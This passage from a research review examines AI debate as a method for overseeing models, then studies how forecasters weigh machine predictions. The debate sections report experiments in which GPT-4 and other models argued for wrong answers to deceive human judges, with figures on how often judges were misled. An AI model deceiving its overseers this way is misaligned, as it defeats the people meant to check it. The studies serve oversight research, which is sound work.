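A case for each side may not help readers who can't check the facts. For example, ChatGPT argued for and against a false claim that Joe Torre, a baseball manager, ranked third in history for wins. Its supporting argument repeated that he was third, while its opposing argument gave his actual rank, fifth. Both sounded confident, and a reader without the source couldn't tell which figure was wrong. In 42% of the comments the researchers analysed, participants said they had gone by which side was more convincing.

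Readers had an easier task when ChatGPT argued badly. Sometimes it agreed that a claim was true despite instructions to refute it, so readers could infer that it had found little to say against the claim. A better model might argue persuasively for any answer and remove this clue.

### Two debaters or one adviser

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers and reply to each other, and a person decides which answer is right. The method assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

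In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this first with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had the full story and could show the judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Other judges instead questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

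Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser, a statistically significant difference. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

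Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its sessions as a single adviser. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also revealed much less useful evidence than the human debaters did.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help on the same kind of task with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one adviser, and 60% with no help. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

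The researchers also made the systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the one most likely to win over a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The judges in this part of the study were language models, so the result may not hold for people. Khan and colleagues also warn that the results depended on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't detect it.

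A single AI adviser can keep misleading people if nobody tells them when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Reviewers in many jobs learn the correct answer late or never, so they might not discover a bad adviser just by talking to it.

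### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction debates had no view about the answer beforehand, whereas an opposing argument has to change the mind of a reviewer who has already accepted a model's error.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. They judged claims about the disease, then either questioned two opposing AI debaters or one AI adviser, and judged the claim again. The adviser again argued for a randomly chosen answer. Combining the published results by whether the adviser was right gives these figures:

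| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 61% | 60% |

People did better with debate than with a single adviser, but largely because the adviser was wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would do better with the adviser alone once it was right about 70% of the time. Many models in use are more accurate than that. Debate therefore seems most useful when a model is unreliable or might be deceptive, and much less useful as a routine check on good recommendations.

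Debate also helped more by keeping people from abandoning correct answers than by correcting wrong ones. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Among people who were most confident in a wrong answer, debate changed a third of the answers, while a single adviser changed 42%. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect debate to be especially good at correcting firmly held errors.

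*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence later judgments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, but was almost unchanged with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

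This is weaker evidence for debate than the size of the gain suggests. The debate group started 10 percentage points lower, and its final score was not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and if those were the sizes, the difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant, although Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to those questions.

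An organisation could save time by having another model judge the debate, but debate may not make every model more accurate. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop of borderline significance. Debate may therefore need a human judge, and the benefit has to justify the time that person spends.

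### When an opposing argument helps

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. A critic finds a convincing flaw in six of the wrong answers, and the reviewer corrects them. If the critic's arguments also lead her to change 5% of the 90 right answers, she introduces four or five new mistakes, for a net gain of only one or two correct answers. If the critic misses half of those six flaws because it tends to make the same errors as the model, she corrects only three answers and ends up with more mistakes than the model alone.

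To be useful, the critic first has to point to something the reviewer can check. The debates about stories provided this through verified quotations, but nobody in Chiang's groups could check whether the AI was biased. A fraud analyst can act on "the warehouse has no record of this delivery" much more easily than on "the model may be unreliable".

The critic should also avoid repeating the first model's mistakes. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote both arguments from the same Wikipedia passages. When those passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, the accuracy of its verdicts fell from 80% to 68%, and the opposing argument couldn't supply what was missing because it drew on the same passages. The critic doesn't always have to be a different system, since the debates about stories worked with two copies of one model. In those debates, each copy had to defend a different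 answer, and the text they both had contained the evidence for the right one.

The critic must also avoid overturning right answers, which is difficult for a program that has to object every time. If it could report finding no serious flaw, it would be more like a sincere dissenter, and the fact that it objected would carry some information. Chiang and colleagues' critic opposed every prediction, so they didn't test one that could find no flaw.

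An institutional red team might meet these conditions better than a chatbot. Its members could consult sources the model did not have, spend days on one assessment and choose which conclusions to attack. But they could also adopt the model's error if they read its output first. The experiments described here used volunteers and short tasks, so they do not show whether red teams in the field correct errors that analysts have adopted from a model.

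An agency could collect such evidence by recording its analysts' judgments before and after they see the model's output, and again after the red team's review, then comparing all three with what turned out to be true. A fair test would have to include some assessments where the model was right.

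## Forecasters who see machine predictions

Forecasting tournaments already collect much of the data needed to study anchoring on AI predictions. Participants predict figures such as exchange rates, or estimate the chance of events such as a party winning an election, and the organisers score their forecasts once the outcome is known. Some organisers also show participants a model's prediction, so researchers can study how much it changes their forecasts and whether those forecasts improve.

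### How much weight a prediction deserves

Suppose a forecaster estimates how many thousand people will cross a border next month. Her estimates have a standard error of 20, which is roughly how far she typically misses by, and a model's have a standard error of 10. Assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If she gives the model a weight of w and her own estimate the rest, the average squared error of the combined forecast (its error variance) is

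(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

This is smallest when

w = human error variance / (human error variance + model error variance) = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

| Weight on the model | Standard error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 20 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 (copies it) | 10 |

Collins's argument that following advice can be rational applies here, because a forecaster who gives this model a weight below 0.6 would do better to copy it. A technique that cut the weight she gives the model from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise her error from 10 to 14.3, even though it would look like a success against anchoring. If she were more accurate than the model, with a standard error of 10 against its 20, the same cut would reduce her error from 12.6 to 9.2.

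### Statistical models in a tournament

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and models together could forecast world events better than people alone. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied unpaid volunteers on SAGE, one team's platform, over about seven months. All the volunteers saw a chart of past values, such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won. A random half also saw a prediction from ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates a series from its own past.

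Nobody who saw the model's prediction gave an estimate beforehand, so the researchers used the forecasts of the chart-only group as a stand-in. They calculated what weight on the model's prediction would best turn those forecasts into the ones made by people who saw it. The weight averaged only 0.14.

More skilled forecasters gave the model about twice as much weight as less skilled ones (0.15 versus 0.07 when it did not support their existing view). The more skilled forecasters also gave it more weight on questions where it outperformed most people, while the less skilled showed no clear sign of doing so.

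Both groups gave the model more weight when it supported the view they probably already held, and Abeliuk and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. But a rational forecaster could produce the same pattern. Suppose she thinks an event has a 70% chance, and a model with independent evidence says 85%. If the chance was 50% before any evidence, she should go up to 93% by Bayes' rule, which is higher than the model's figure. If the model says 40%, she should go down only to 61%, less than a third of the way. If weight is measured by how far she moves toward the model's figure, she would seem to give the model far more weight when it agrees with her.

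It is also unclear whether a weight of 0.14 on the model was too low. People and the model were about equally accurate, so the best weight would be 0.5 if their errors were independent. But when the researchers simulated a higher weight on every question, accuracy fell more where the model did poorly than it rose where the model did well. They conclude that people were right to rely mainly on their own views unless they had strong reason to expect the model to do better.

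*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test from 2019, with 398 questions and paid participants. The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of SAGE. Another 538 people used a separate platform without charts or predictions. Scores were adjusted for each question's difficulty, with 0 as the average and lower scores being better.

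| What people saw | Average score | Score that the best quarter matched or beat |
|---|---|---|
| No charts or predictions | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a prediction | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable predictions | 0.002 | −0.508 |

The predictions helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, who did no better than people without charts or predictions. Letting people adjust the model made little difference, partly because they rarely did. The models covered only 177 of the 398 questions, so these results, averaged over all the questions, probably understate any effect of seeing a prediction.

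### Good and bad advice from a language model

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions about the end of that year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, for their paper *AI-Augmented Predictions*. Some could get forecasts from GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and discuss them with it. This model was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Others used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

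The poor assistant really was poor. When the researchers asked both versions directly, the well-prompted one overestimated the number of refugees and migrants by 20% and the other by 471%. Yet people did better with either one than with the control model:

| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the bitcoin question | Error of the median forecast without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
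| No forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Well prompted | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately poor | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The bitcoin question asked about the network's computing power, and many people may have mistaken this for the currency's price. Those with the poor assistant gave far higher figures, which were closer to the truth. When that question is excluded, people did significantly better with good advice than with bad. The researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data, but their reason for doing so is plausible.

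When the bitcoin question is excluded, the poor assistant reduced people's average error but, as the last column shows, made the group's median forecast worse than the control group's. It may have prevented some wild guesses while drawing many other people towards the same wrong number, an error that taking the median can't correct.

Schoenegger and colleagues didn't collect forecasts before people used the assistant, so the experiment can't show how far anyone's forecast moved. It also can't show whether people would have done better with no AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate why the assistants helped.

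### Experiments with newer systems

GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, and the best weight to give a current model may be much higher. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its running comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work. Its objection is fair, but most people who consult a model are not superforecasters.

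*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of predictions about new ventures, found no gain from adding human judgment to a model's predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions ranked the ventures as accurately alone as when the researchers combined them with the best human's.

People who can consult a good model may still forecast much worse than it does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found no influence of language models on forecasts at Metaculus, a public forecasting site, beyond what movement towards the truth could explain. But it compared forecasts from before ChatGPT's release with forecasts made only a few months after, and had little chance of detecting a small effect.

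*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot with more recent questions. Teams of three people forecast events that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and each person entered their own forecast. Some teams had no AI, and others had one of four models, from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always said 50% would score 25.

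| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, on average | | 5.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than those without it and far worse than the models alone. Nine people did better than the models, which Ming attributes to traits such as curiosity and intellectual humility. This explanation needs caution because she sorted people after the event by how they had used the AI, and the nine could have come from as few as three teams. Oddly, people who mostly adopted the models' answers had almost twice the models' error.

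In other recent experiments, people moved much more than the 0.14 found in the tournament. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation, and then revised their forecast. They gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 to a personal one, and their final forecasts were more accurate on average in every part of the experiment. When they saw both recommendations, they gave their own first forecast a weight of only 0.35.

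People also adjust their estimates towards inaccurate predictions. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, a study of matches at the 2024 Olympic Games, gave participants win probabilities that were deliberately too high or too low. Their estimates moved towards these figures, slightly more when the figures were labelled as coming from an AI than from an expert.

### Whether training changed the influence

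No published experiment appears to have tested whether a base-rate check, or an instruction to consider the opposite, changes how much a model's prediction influences a forecaster. Schoenegger and colleagues varied the use of base rates, but they gave the instructions to the model rather than to the human forecasters.

The closest test of training is in the 2019 tournament. Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned people either to take about 30 minutes of training or to read popular articles about forecasting. The training taught probabilistic reasoning, explained how the models worked, and warned against trusting them too little or too much. The trained group's forecasts were more accurate by a little over half a standard deviation. But the researchers don't report whether the trained group gave the models more or less weight, and the lessons on probability could account for the whole gain.

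Ming tested a version of cognitive forcing on a separate group of 30 people, using a model that asked questions and withheld its answer. In this group, 30% reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% in the main study. But those she judged would otherwise have copied the model's answer scored 14.9, compared with 10.4 for people who could copy, so withholding the answer seems to have made their forecasts worse. The group used a version of the weakest model and rated the experience only 1 or 2 out of 10.

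### Combining forecasts by formula

An organisation could collect a forecaster's estimate before she sees the model's and combine the two by formula, with weights based on their past accuracy. It would then not need to correct how she weighs the two herself. In the border example, she would report her estimate and the software would give it a weight of 0.2.

SAGE did something similar, although some of its forecasters had already seen a model's prediction. Its best formula gave a model as much weight as eight average forecasters on questions with a suitable data series, and as much as four on other questions. A model with a weight of eight would supply 40% of the result if 12 average forecasters had answered, and 80% if only two had. This makes the method useful when an organisation has many questions and few people. When the researchers deleted human forecasts at random, SAGE's accuracy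 held up better with the models than without them.

The gain was modest. SAGE's best official forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.3398 for the best forecasts from the separate platform. But SAGE's formula also included forecasts from that platform, so it drew on about twice as many people. Adding the models' forecasts to the formula accounted for only about 3% of the improvement. Most came from a better way of combining human forecasts and from the additional forecasters, many of whom had seen a model's prediction.

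*Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020) describes a system that learned its weights from data in the same project. Adding machine forecasts to human ones improved the system's accuracy only when it could identify which person or model had made each forecast.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for yes-or-no judgments. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. In simulations with existing data from ten sets of judgments, including medical diagnoses and predictions of rearrest, the rule was more accurate in all ten sets than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

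The rule did better because people who saw the AI's advice resisted it too much. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently reached the right answer 71% of the time. The rule was 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the rule is more accurate overall if the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases, and this AI was right in 77%.

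The rule requires a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. It also loses information when people forecast in probabilities. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies the rule to geopolitical questions by first converting each forecast to a yes or no, so forecasts of 55% and 95% are treated the same.

### What breaks the formula

The weight of 0.8 assumed unrelated errors, but a forecaster and a model that read the same news will often make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the model becomes

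(human variance − r × human error × model error) / (human variance + model variance − 2r × human error × model error)

If the forecaster's standard error is 20, the model's is 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200) = 1. The forecaster's estimate no longer adds anything, and an organisation that kept the weight at 0.8 would have an error of 10.6, slightly worse than the model's 10.

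More encouragingly, the scores of the 2019 tournament's best model and of its combined human forecasts had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions, so they tended to do well on different ones. Current AI systems may overlap more with other sources. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) points out that ForecastBench gives entrants the market price on its market questions, and that 442 of the 527 forecasters it had tested scored worse than that price. An analyst who combined an entrant's forecast with the market price could count the price twice.

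Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Averaging two equally accurate models with that correlation would reduce an error of 10 to only 9.4, compared with 7.1 if their errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a real surprise makes every forecaster miss in the same direction. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that leading models' predictions were highly correlated, and got the best results by combining accurate models that made different mistakes.

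A formula can also fail when the world changes, because its weights come from the past. Suppose a war closes the usual routes and the model's standard error rises from 10 to 40, while the forecaster's stays at 20. If the formula still gives the model a weight of 0.8, the combined error is 32, much worse than the forecaster's own. The best weight would now be 0.2, but nobody can calculate that until enough new outcomes are known. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, consider geopolitics particularly difficult for algorithms because much of the evidence is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. The SAGE models also sometimes failed because of bad data.

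The forecaster may also have information that the model lacks. If she has just learned that the government will close the border tomorrow, she might estimate 10,000 crossings, while the model, based on data from past months, predicts 60,000. The formula would give 50,000, which leaves out most of the effect of her information.

Letting a forecaster override the formula would help when she knows a fact the model lacks, but she could also use that freedom whenever she felt confident. In the tournament, only the more skilled forecasters clearly recognised when the model deserved more weight. The researchers' software could predict only slightly better than chance when the model would beat the combined human forecast. An organisation could limit overrides to cases where the forecaster names a specific fact and someone confirms that the model did not have it.
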